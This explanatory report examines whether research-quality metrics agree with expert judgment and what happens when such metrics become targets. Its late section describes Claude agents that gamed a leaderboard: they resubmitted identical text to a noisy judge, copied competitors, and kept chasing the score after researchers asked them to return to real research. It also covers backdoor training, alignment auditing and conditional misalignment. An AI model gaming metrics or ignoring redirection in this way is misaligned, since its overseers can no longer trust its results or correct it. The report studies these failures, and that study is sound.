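Even the same trait may carry over only partly to a new task. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), researchers trained a model to stay within its permissions on one type of task, and it then committed no violations in 48 attempts. On a resource-allocation task, it still broke the rules for profit in 27.4% of runs, compared with 45.2% for a model that had learned only to do the first task well.

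Language can also limit how well the effects of training carry over. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, reports that safety training in widely used languages often works less well in languages with little training text. An evaluation suite written only in English would miss this.

A model can also pass the usual tests and still misbehave in particular contexts. According to Domingues and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that some remedies for emergent misalignment only hide it until something in the prompt triggers it. Held-out metrics need to cover situations that resemble the harmful training data, since those are the most likely triggers.

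Developers can't hold out a metric for a failure that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that could work on a task for a long time. During limited use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures before restoring access to a limited group.

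## Do metrics of research quality agree with experts and each other?

Metrics of research quality agree fairly well with each other, weakly with experts about single papers, and often strongly with experts about whole institutions. Research is a hard case because the usual standard, expert judgment, is itself noisy. If a paper's citation count and a reviewer's rating differ, either could be wrong. Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, point out that only an independent third measure, which nobody has, could show which is closer to the truth.

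### Thirty-nine ways to rank journals

In *A principal component analysis of 39 scientific impact measures*, Bollen, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2009) ranked about 7,500 journals in 39 ways. Some measures, such as the Journal Impact Factor, used citations. The Impact Factor is the average number of citations in one year to the articles a journal published in the previous two years. Other measures used logs of 346 million actions by people looking up articles online. Both groups included network measures such as PageRank, which gives a citation more weight if it comes from an important journal.

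Bollen and colleagues dropped two of the measures because they correlated with almost nothing. Most of the other 37 had an average correlation between 0.6 and 0.7 with the rest. The first three components explained 66.1%, 17.3% and 9.2% of the variance. These components describe how the measures' patterns of correlation differ, so the 66.1% is not a general factor. The measures' positions on each component add up to zero, which removes whatever they all have in common. With correlations this high, an ordinary analysis of the rankings would have found a general component explaining about 70% or more of the variance.

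The first component separates usage measures from citation measures. Bollen and colleagues suggest that it contrasts rapid signs of impact with delayed ones, because the citation measures closest to the usage group include one that counts only citations from the year of publication. They call this interpretation speculative. The second component seems to separate popularity (many citations from any source) from prestige (a central place in the network). The Impact Factor lies at the edge of the map, and its average correlation with the other measures is only 0.59.

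Some of this structure comes from the data sources. The usage measures correlated at 0.93 on average, but they all came from the same logs. Betweenness, which measures how often a journal lies on the shortest path between two others, provides better evidence because it was calculated from both citations and usage. Citation betweenness correlated at 0.73 with usage betweenness but at only 0.52 with the Impact Factor, which is also based on citations. A journal's place in the network therefore seems to be a real property that can be measured with either kind of data.

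Much of the general agreement could also be due to size. A journal that publishes more articles gets more citations, more readers and more links to other journals. The Impact Factor and several other measures that divide by the number of articles agreed least with the rest.

### Metrics against the UK's expert panels

The United Kingdom assesses its universities' research through the Research Excellence Framework (REF). In 2014, expert panels rated each paper or other output from zero to four stars for its originality, significance and rigor combined. HEFCE's *The Metric Tide* (2015), a report by the body that funded English universities, compared these ratings with 15 metrics for almost 149,000 outputs. These are some of the correlations:

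| | All years | Published 2008 | Published 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal rank | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Google Scholar citations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Citations | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Saves in the reference manager Mendeley | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Tweets | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Downloads | −0.02 | 0.03 | −0.04 |

Citations match the ratings better for older papers because they take years to accumulate. The correlation also varies widely by field. Among papers from 2008, it was 0.68 in clinical medicine, 0.61 in physics, 0.29 in mathematics and −0.09 in philosophy. Adjusting for each field's citation habits raised the overall correlation only from 0.25 to 0.28.

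HEFCE also tested how well citations could pick out the four-star papers. Of the papers above a cutoff of 41 citations, 51% had four stars, compared with 24% of all papers from 2008. About half of the four-star papers were above the cutoff, but the share was 93% in clinical medicine and only 21% in mathematics, so separate cutoffs for each field would have worked better. Citations were less useful for finding papers with at least three stars, which made up 82% of the papers above a lower cutoff and 76% of all papers. HEFCE concluded that metrics can't provide a "like-for-like replacement" for peer review.

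### Why institutions agree better than papers

Traag and Waltman objected that the REF exists to assess institutions, and that errors about single papers can cancel when one averages over many.

As an invented example, suppose that a paper's citation score and its review score each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.3. The institution accounts for 10% of the variance in each score, and citations and reviewers agree perfectly about which institutions are better. The institutions then contribute 0.1 to the covariance, and differences between papers from the same institution contribute the other 0.2. Averaging over *n* papers leaves the institution's part unchanged and divides the rest by *n*:

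correlation of averages = (0.1 + 0.2/*n*) / (0.1 + 0.9/*n*)

The table also shows what happens if citations and reviewers agree less well about institutions, with a correlation of 0.5 between the institutional parts:

| Papers per institution | Perfect agreement about institutions | Agreement of 0.5 about institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.48 |

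Citations and reviews that correlate weakly for single papers may therefore show either strong or mediocre agreement about institutions, and only data on institutions can show which is true. Averaging also preserves shared errors. If famous universities get both more citations and kinder reviews than their papers deserve, the two averages will agree very well even though both overrate those universities.

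Traag and Waltman compared each institution's share of four-star outputs in the REF with its share of papers among the most cited 10% in their field. The correlation was 0.86 in physics and above 0.8 in economics, clinical medicine, chemistry and public health. It was lower in other fields, and only 0.39 in mathematics.

The correlation in mathematics rises to 0.96 if one compares the number of top papers instead of their share, because large departments have more of everything. Traag and Waltman show that two unrelated scores can correlate at 0.7 to 0.8 once one multiplies both by the size of the institution. They therefore prefer to ask how much an institution's result would change if citations replaced reviewers. In biology, the totals correlated at 0.98, but the switch would change the median institution's number of top papers by 32%. This matters because each four-star output brought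 in about £10,000 a year.

In physics, the median change would be 12%. Repeating the peer review might change results by a similar amount, but this comparison relies on a simulation because the REF published no independent second ratings.

In *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level*, Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo (2020) used 4,560 papers from 78 Italian universities, each scored by two independent reviewers on a scale from 3 to 30. For single papers, predictions from citations differed from one reviewer's score by a median of about 3 points, as did the other reviewer's score. Both differences were smaller for institutions, and in most fields they were about equal. In physics, however, the median difference for institutions was 1.9 points for citations and 1.0 for the second set of reviewers.

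Matching one reviewer is a low bar, as Traag and colleagues acknowledge, since real assessments often use several. The median difference can also make a weak metric look accurate, because if reviewers' scores are close together, predicting the average score for every paper would miss by only a few points. And reviewers may know which journal published a paper or how often others have cited it, which would make part of the agreement circular.

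*On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (2018) defends comparing the two methods on single papers, at least for the Italian assessments. In the sciences, Italy's panels used citation and journal data, and sent a paper to reviewers if the two conflicted. If a university's result depends on which method scored each of its papers, the methods need to give similar scores to the same paper, or at least equally high scores on average.

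### Two committees read the same papers

In 2014, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, ran the best-known test of how much experts agree. Its organizers sent 10% of submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

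*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2021, when the conference had more than five times as many submissions. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%, compared with the 35.1% expected if they had accepted the same share at random. About half of the accepted papers would again have changed if the review had been rerun.

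The committees' average scores correlated at 0.59, which is higher than their disagreement about accepted papers suggests. If scores are normally distributed, two committees with this correlation that each accept 22.7% of papers should share 51% of their choices, close to the actual 49%. The committees disagreed more about the top papers. They picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations and agreed on only three, while the same calculation predicts about seven. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that these choices also depended on things like whether a paper would interest a broad audience.

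Cortes and Lawrence split the variance of the 2014 scores into three parts: 1.28 for what reviewers of a paper agreed on, 0.24 for how strict each reviewer was, and 1.27 for each reviewer's own opinion. After correcting for strictness, two reviewers should correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50. Cortes and Lawrence compare this with the correlation of 0.55 between the committees, but each committee's score was an average of at least three reviewers. Averages of three should correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75. The lower correlation between the committees suggests that reviewers on the same committee shared opinions that the other committee didn't, perhaps because they discussed the paper.

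Experts may agree even less about work that has already passed review. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, analyzed 239,521 ratings in which experts labeled published biomedical papers good, very good or exceptional. Differences in the experts' strictness explained 26% of the variance in ratings, and differences between papers explained 18%. The experts had chosen papers they thought worth recommending, so the papers varied less in quality than a random sample would.

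Ward and colleagues also fitted a more detailed model that let each expert value qualities such as novelty differently. They report that experts explained 61% of the variance in this model, and papers and journals only 7%. These shares are hard to reconcile with the 42% they give for the model's overall fit. The experts also tagged the papers' qualities themselves, so an expert who was impressed by a paper may have both tagged it as a new finding and rated it highly. For both reasons, the simpler comparison of 26% with 18% is safer.

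### Review scores and later citations

Reviewers could agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by the number of references. They looked up the papers' citations seven years later to see whether the 2014 scores had predicted them.

Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers that the researchers could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

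Part of this contrast would appear even if reviewers judged all papers equally well, because correlations are lower within a narrow range of scores. If scores and citations correlated at 0.30 among all submissions, the expected correlation would be about 0.22 among the lowest-scoring three quarters and 0.15 among the highest-scoring quarter. The actual correlation of 0.05 is lower than 0.15, but its standard error is 0.05, so the difference could be chance. Still, one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

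Reviewers also rated their confidence in their reviews, and this rating predicted the accepted papers' citations better than the quality score did, with a correlation of 0.25. The two committees' confidence ratings correlated at 0.39, so something about the papers must have influenced them. Cortes and Lawrence suspect it was clarity, since a clearly written paper is easier to judge and to build on.

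### One impression or several?

Reviewers often rate originality, rigor and significance separately. Using several sub-scores together helps only if each adds something to the reviewer's overall impression. *Reliability and Comparability of Peer Review Results* (2013) examined panels that assessed research at two Belgian universities. Almost every pair of sub-scores correlated, and any given citation metric was related about equally strongly to all of them. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would research groups that are good or bad at everything.

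The NeurIPS data contain some evidence that reviewers judge impact separately from quality. Reviewers rated whether a paper might have a major impact, and this rating correlated with the accepted papers' citations at 0.16, compared with 0.05 for quality. But the two committees' impact ratings correlated at only 0.27, about half as strongly as their quality scores. The impact rating had only two possible values, which lowers correlations, but reviewers also seem to agree less about impact. Cortes and Lawrence suggest scoring clarity, rigor, significance and originality separately and having the program committee decide how to combine them, so that reviewers don't each apply their own weights.

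Language models can separate the sub-scores more cleanly, but some of the sub-scores may still be uninformative. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a model rated finance papers on correctness, exposition, originality and significance. Its correctness score was almost uncorrelated with originality (0.05) and significance (−0.08), so a single impression can't explain all of its scores. Only correctness and exposition predicted publication. The model's overall score, which mixed all four, predicted publication less well than either did alone. Publication is an imperfect standard, but the result shows how uninformative metrics can weaken a composite.

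### Language models as reviewers

*Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) reports that many language models can produce rankings of papers that correlate positively with expert scores. Their raw scores are inaccurate, but averaging several answers from the same model improves its rankings. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) explains that the raw scores tend to cluster around one value. A model that gives nearly every paper three stars can still rank papers usefully if its average scores differ slightly between papers.

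The models in this research are often given only a title and abstract, so they can't check the methods or the data. They probably aren't just relying on a paper's reputation, because *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) notes that ChatGPT can rarely identify the journal from the title and abstract.

These studies have a weak standard of comparison. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) points out that earlier work relied on the researchers' own scores or on stand-ins for quality. A common stand-in is the average REF score of the department that submitted the paper. Using this average usually makes a model look worse than it is, because a department's papers vary in quality. It could also make a model look better than it is, if the model recognizes the topics that strong departments work on but can't tell good papers on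 those topics from bad ones.

In *Tech Overview*, Jiang and Ng describe an AI reviewer that reads the full paper and searches for related work. It rates seven qualities, including originality, soundness and clarity, and a formula fitted to 150 conference submissions combines the ratings into one score. On 147 other submissions, the correlation between its scores and one human reviewer's was 0.42, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers.

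This makes the AI about as good as one reviewer, but far from the best possible result. If reviewers' personal opinions are independent, a perfect measure of what they have in common would correlate with a single reviewer at √0.41, or 0.64. The AI also predicted acceptance less well than a human score did, though Jiang and Ng note that the human scores had influenced the decisions.

### Judging AI safety proposals

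Experts agree even less about research that nobody has done yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated them. Four researchers rated each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their ratings.

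Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a researcher from the other pair only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. After the discussions, and counting only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, agreement rose to 68%. The breakdown shows where the gain came from:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak confidence | 56% | 46% |
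| Medium confidence | 49% | 42% |
| Strong confidence | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion by itself didn't raise agreement. It may have helped researchers recognize which of their judgments were reliable, but the rise from 59% to 68% is based on 76 and 65 comparisons, respectively, and could be due to chance. Counting only strongly confident judgments also raises agreement partly by leaving out the hard cases, since fewer than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion met that standard.

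The recorded discussions show why researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalize. In 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. Discussion can easily correct a misreading, but it can't settle how an untried technique will perform.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores matched this preference an estimated 77% of the time. Among researchers who had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%, but this comparison covered only 50 pairs. Of the models they tested in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 matched the preference most often, at 60%, and most of the others were close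 to chance.

With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which, given its overall accuracy, implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how closely a proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to. Removing the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Part of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers may therefore come from this overweighting, which can be corrected.

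Baig and colleagues note that other benchmarks use citations instead of expert preferences. TastyBench (2025) uses citation velocity, the speed at which papers gather citations. This avoids disagreement between raters but relies on a different idea of quality. Papers on crowded topics gather citations quickly, while useful work on a neglected risk may not. Since review scores hardly predicted citations among accepted NeurIPS papers, a model could do well on one kind of benchmark and badly on the other.

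### How much agreement is enough?

The answer depends on what people do with the scores. If two sets of scores are normally distributed, their correlation determines how often they agree on which of two random papers is better, and how much their top tenths overlap:

| Correlation | Agreement on the better of two papers | Overlap of the top tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 60% | 22% |
| 0.55 | 69% | 36% |
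| 0.86 | 83% | 63% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 78% |

The percentages for TASTE aren't directly comparable with these, because its pairs exclude close calls.

Decisions about a single paper or person need the most agreement. The correlation of 0.3 typical of citations in the REF and the 0.55 between two NeurIPS committees are both too low to decide whom to hire or which paper deserves a prize. Adding reviewers raises the correlation slowly. If individual reviewers' scores correlate at 0.41 and their errors are independent, two panels need about 13 reviewers each before their averages correlate at 0.9. A weakly correlated score can still help decide which papers to read first, as long as a low score doesn't exclude a paper.

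Assessing institutions requires much less agreement about each paper than assessing individual papers does, provided the errors don't favor particular institutions. A reasonable standard is that switching to metrics should change an institution's funding no more than repeating the peer review would. Physics in the UK may meet this standard, but biology doesn't, despite its correlation of 0.98.

A weak judge can also compare two sources of research, such as two AI systems that write proposals, if there are enough proposals. Suppose one system's proposals are always better and the judge picks the better proposal 60% of the time. Over 400 independent pairs, that system should win about 240, far more than the 200 expected by chance. But if the judge favors proposals that closely answer the question, a system whose proposals do this can win with worse ideas, and more pairs will make the wrong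 result look more certain.

Even a correlation of 0.95 in existing research can't show whether the scores would still track quality if they were used as rewards, because people or models would then try to raise them.

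## What happened when research metrics became targets?

Researchers and AI agents found ways to raise their scores without doing better research, but the damage varied widely. Some metrics also became less informative for reasons that may have had little to do with gaming.

### Citations as a condition of promotion in Italy

Italy is a useful case because it began to reward citations at a known time. After a university reform in 2010, rules published in June 2012 required anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor to get national accreditation. In the sciences, medicine and engineering, candidates normally had to beat the median for current holders of the rank on at least two of three metrics: journal articles, citations and the h-index. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. A committee then made the final decision.

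The counts included scientists' citations of their own work. Citing oneself could therefore raise two of the three metrics, and two were enough.

Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for the effect in national data. They wanted to catch citation clubs as well, whose members agree to cite each other and so don't show up as self-citers. For each country, they calculated the share of citations that came from papers with an author in the same country, which they called inwardness. They compared Italy with the other members of the G10, a group of eleven wealthy countries. The table shows how many percentage points inwardness rose:

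| | 2000–2008 | 2008–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.82 | 8.29 |
| Germany | 1.69 | 5.47 |
| United Kingdom | 1.45 | 4.40 |
| France | 1.57 | 2.68 |
| United States | 0.14 | 2.87 |
| Average of the ten countries other than Italy | 1.18 | 3.55 |

Italy's inwardness moved roughly with that of the other countries in the first period and rose 4.7 points more than their average in the second. Italy had the largest rise in 23 of 27 fields. More international collaboration can also raise inwardness, because a French citation of a paper by French and Italian authors counts as domestic for both countries. But Italy collaborated comparatively little, and its collaboration showed no unusual increase. Baccini and colleagues also thought it implausible that Italian researchers in nearly every field had suddenly turned to topics of mainly national interest, and concluded that strategic citation was the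 most likely explanation.

### How much of the rise was gaming?

One flaw in the study made inwardness appear to rise everywhere. Self-citations tend to arrive early, and papers from 2000 had 17 years to collect citations while papers from 2016 had only one. Baccini and Petrovich (2023) corrected this in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* by counting citations only from the year of publication and the year after. With this correction, self-citation rates fell in most of the 50 countries they studied. Italy was still the only G10 country with an anomalous trend, diverging from the others from 2010 onward.

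That date is slightly too early. With the shorter window, all citations of 2010 papers came from 2010 and 2011, before Italy published the accreditation rules. Scientists may have anticipated the rules, or something else may have started the change.

Italy's inwardness also rose more than any other G10 country's in economics and the humanities, where the accreditation rules didn't use citations. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the database covers Italian work in the humanities poorly and separate national research assessments also relied on citations. But it suggests that the accreditation rules weren't the only cause.

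Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, object that inwardness covers many people who never sought accreditation. They instead followed 15,037 professors in fields where the rules did use citations, and counted only citations of a professor's own earlier papers. After they controlled for factors such as the number of earlier papers and coauthors, self-citations per paper were 9.5% higher in 2013–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase depended on what professors had to gain:

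| Professors | Incentive after 2012 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant and associate, not accredited | Needed accreditation for promotion | 15.0% |
| Full | Needed high scores only to join the committees | 9.9% |
| Assistant, accredited | Qualified for the next rank but not the top one | 4.2% |
| Associate, accredited | Already qualified for the top rank | 3.3% |

This pattern is stronger evidence than the national trend that the incentive mattered. But the accredited professors had already cited themselves more than the others before 2012, so part of the contrast could be a return to more typical levels. Some of the new self-citations may also have been legitimate ones that authors had previously left out.

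The average increase in self-citations was too small to distort citation counts much. Abramo and colleagues mention a Norwegian study in which self-citations made up 11% of all citations. If Italy is similar, 9.5% more self-citations would raise a professor's total by about 1%. The Norwegian study also estimated that each self-citation attracts about three citations from others within five years, so the gain could reach about 4%. That could lift someone over a threshold, but it would hardly change the ranking of most professors. But the study of individuals can't detect citation clubs, so it may miss some of the gaming.

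About 41% of professors didn't increase their self-citation rate, and they may have lost out to colleagues who did. Excluding self-citations would remove this advantage, but Abramo and colleagues point out that it would discard about ten older, presumably legitimate self-citations for each new one. They report that far fewer unproductive scholars became professors after the reform. A threshold can keep out unproductive scholars even if people just below it pad their numbers.

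Baccini and Petrovich found unusual trends in eleven countries besides Italy, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, all of which had introduced direct or indirect rewards for publications or citations. In Indonesia, a national index that combined papers, citations and the h-index influenced grants and promotions. Several of its top scorers had published in low-quality journals, cited themselves excessively or formed networks to cite each other.

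Belgium, Croatia and Sweden use citations to evaluate universities but showed no such anomaly. Baccini and Petrovich suggest that researchers change their citation habits when the reward directly affects their own careers or salaries. But they looked for policies after finding the unusual trends, and they acknowledge they can't establish cause and effect.

### The h-index and scientific awards

The h-index correlates much less with scientific reputation than it used to. In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, Koltun and Hafner (2021) compared the h-indexes of 1,000 highly cited scientists in each of four fields with their awards, such as Nobel Prizes and memberships of national academies. In physics, the rank correlation between the h-index and the number of awards stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, but had fallen to 0.00 by 2019.

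Very large author lists are the most obvious possible cause. Highly cited physicists had an average of 121 coauthors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019. Large collaborations list every member on every paper, and each member gets full credit for all the citations.

To remove this effect, Koltun and Hafner tested a version called h-frac, which divides each paper's citations equally among its authors before calculating the index. For example, a physicist with 100 papers, each with 3,000 authors and 300 citations, would have an h-index of 100 but an h-frac of 0, because each paper would count for only a tenth of a citation. A colleague with 40 papers, each with four authors and 200 citations, would score 40 on both. The h-index's correlation with awards, averaged over the four fields and two databases, fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019, while h-frac's rose from 0.28 to 0.32.

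The largest collaborations explain only part of the decline. When Koltun and Hafner left out scientists who averaged more than 100 coauthors per paper, the h-index still declined strongly while h-frac stayed stable. They attribute this to a broader growth in author lists. The sample may also exaggerate the decline. Koltun and Hafner chose scientists who had many citations at the end of the period, and selecting people on something so close to the h-index weakens its correlation with anything else. This would affect h-frac less, because they didn't divide citations among coauthors when choosing the sample.

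None of this shows that physicists added coauthors to raise their scores. Physicists introduced the h-index in 2005, but they also began to run experiments that need thousands of people, such as those at the Large Hadron Collider. Changes in how people work can make a metric unreliable even if nobody games it. If h-frac became a target, scientists would have a reason to leave deserving colleagues off their papers, so its stability so far doesn't show how reliable it would be as a target.

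The traditional citation metrics in the study stayed about as correlated with each other as before. An evaluator who judged them by whether they agreed would have missed the decline, just as the teacher who compares five essay marks would miss the students' padding.

### Important papers that their authors may not understand

In theoretical computer science, AI can help someone write an important paper without deeply understanding the problem. A proof of an important theorem used to be good evidence of both the paper's importance and its author's understanding, because finding one usually required that understanding.

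That evidence is weaker if an AI supplied the ideas or corrected the mistakes. *Experimental Program* describes how STOC, a leading conference in the field, offered authors comments from a tool based on Google's Gemini before they submitted papers for its 2026 edition. One purpose was to help them find technical mistakes. An author who uses such a tool can produce a more reliable paper without understanding the problem any better.

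Reviewers can't easily notice the difference, because they judge the paper and not the person. STOC's *General Information* announces double-blind reviewing, so reviewers there don't see the authors' names.

A correct proof is just as useful to someone who only needs the theorem, whoever found it. Hiring committees have a bigger problem, because they use papers to judge people. They could ask candidates to explain their proofs in person and answer questions about them.

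### AI agents that chase a leaderboard

AI agents that do research can start gaming a metric within hours. In 2026 Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization, gave three alignment research tasks to teams of four to six Claude agents. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. Every submission received a score on a held-out evaluation, and the scores appeared on a leaderboard that all the agents could see. The agents couldn't see the evaluation questions, but they could still use the scores to optimize against the evaluation by trial and error.

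The researchers also copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy what its goal was. Another model rated how closely the answer and the agent's behavior matched what the researchers wanted, from 0 for an agent that pursued only the score to 100 for one that pursued the intended result.

In the first task, the agents had to teach a model bundles of invented concepts, such as a red dog linked to a triangle, so that it could fill in a missing part. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the check-ins showed that one agent had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor, and that another had abandoned the public test to work directly on the held-out score. A third decided the held-out score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions, hoping for a lucky result. Picking the best of many noisy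 scores exaggerates quality, which is also a problem when developers privately test model variants on Chatbot Arena.

The second task was to train a backdoor into a model (a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input) and make it survive further training. The agents reached the top of the scale almost immediately, then invented harder tests and used them to find methods that worked. Arcadia Impact considered this its most successful run by far, and a repeat went much the same way. It thinks that with no score left to raise, the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task. The task may also have been easier to check, since an agent can see for itself whether a backdoor has survived.

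The third task had no such check. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions, and a language model graded the post. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the judge's scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text. When the researchers asked them to return to real research, they mostly kept following the original instruction to maximize the score. A second run with a different Claude model and no interventions ended the same way. One agent that restarted without its earlier context began collecting new data, but it went back to chasing the score after losing first place.

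Three tasks are too few to establish when agents will game a metric. In the third, the instruction to argue for a fixed conclusion may have encouraged the behavior. The check-ins aren't fully reliable, because an agent can lie and asking about its goal may change what it reports. The submission records are stronger evidence, and they show the same repeated attempts in the first and third tasks.

### Should alignment research have a score to raise?

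Some researchers want more alignment research to have a measurable goal. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) makes this case for auditing, which means examining an AI system for hidden goals and other worrying behavior. Marks proposes that researchers build tools for AI agents that audit test models with known flaws, and measure how much each tool raises the agents' success rate. In Anthropic's first experiments of this kind, tools for reading a model's internal activity and for searching its training data seemed to help most.

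A shared metric would give newcomers something definite to work on, show which methods deserve more investment, and make the field less dependent on the opinions of a few leading figures. Marks acknowledges that the metric isn't ready. Only one high-quality test model existed for open-ended audits, and building it had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work.

Richard Ngo objected in a reply to Marks that the best science develops new concepts, which existing metrics can't measure. After Galileo, nobody could have known which metric physicists should improve to make later discoveries. Ngo thinks bad metrics are worse than none because they lead people astray. He also thinks it is healthy for junior researchers in a confusing field to be unsure what to work on and to disagree about which approaches are promising.

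Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but said the question is whether this one is bad. Solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show an insight is real, as physicists did when they built the atomic bomb. This argument answers the claim that measurement and understanding are opposed, but it doesn't show that auditing test models is the right problem to solve.

Two other replies address that question more directly. Ryan Greenblatt worries that the test models differ too much from the most dangerous ones. Current AI systems are bad at hiding their aims, so simply testing their behavior works well on them but may not work on systems that are better at deception. Fabien Roger expects a given tool to succeed almost always on some test models and almost never on others. An average success rate would then depend heavily on which models are in the test set. If a tool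 works on three of ten models, its score is 30%. Adding ten near-copies of one of those three raises the score to 65%, although the tool is no better. Roger therefore thinks building test models that defeat existing methods is more valuable than raising an average by a few points.

Marks notes that people who design AI models rarely exploit the flaws in their metrics, even though they could. This restraint depends on researchers caring about the underlying goal. Arcadia Impact's agents often lacked this restraint, so a metric that works well for human researchers may fail once AI agents do the work.

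The philosopher Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. In some work, a single number measures progress. Empirical science is less clear-cut, but experiments can test its predictions, and people have a good record of evaluating it. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only judge the work by thinking and arguing about it, and they often disagree.

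Alignment research includes empirical and conceptual work. Experiments can test whether a method reduces deception in a given model, but for now people can only argue about whether an overall strategy would keep a far more capable system safe. Carlsmith is therefore more optimistic about automating the empirical work, and expects the conceptual work to be hardest to evaluate. Arcadia Impact's results fit this, since the agents did worst on the task that could be scored only by asking a judge's opinion.

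Conceptual questions can become empirical ones. Ideas about AI deception that were once purely theoretical became testable as models improved. Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first and using it to develop better ways of judging conceptual work, for example by measuring how much better people evaluate difficult arguments with help from AI. The plan depends on being able to tell whether the AI agents assigned to empirical work are doing the research or just raising its score.
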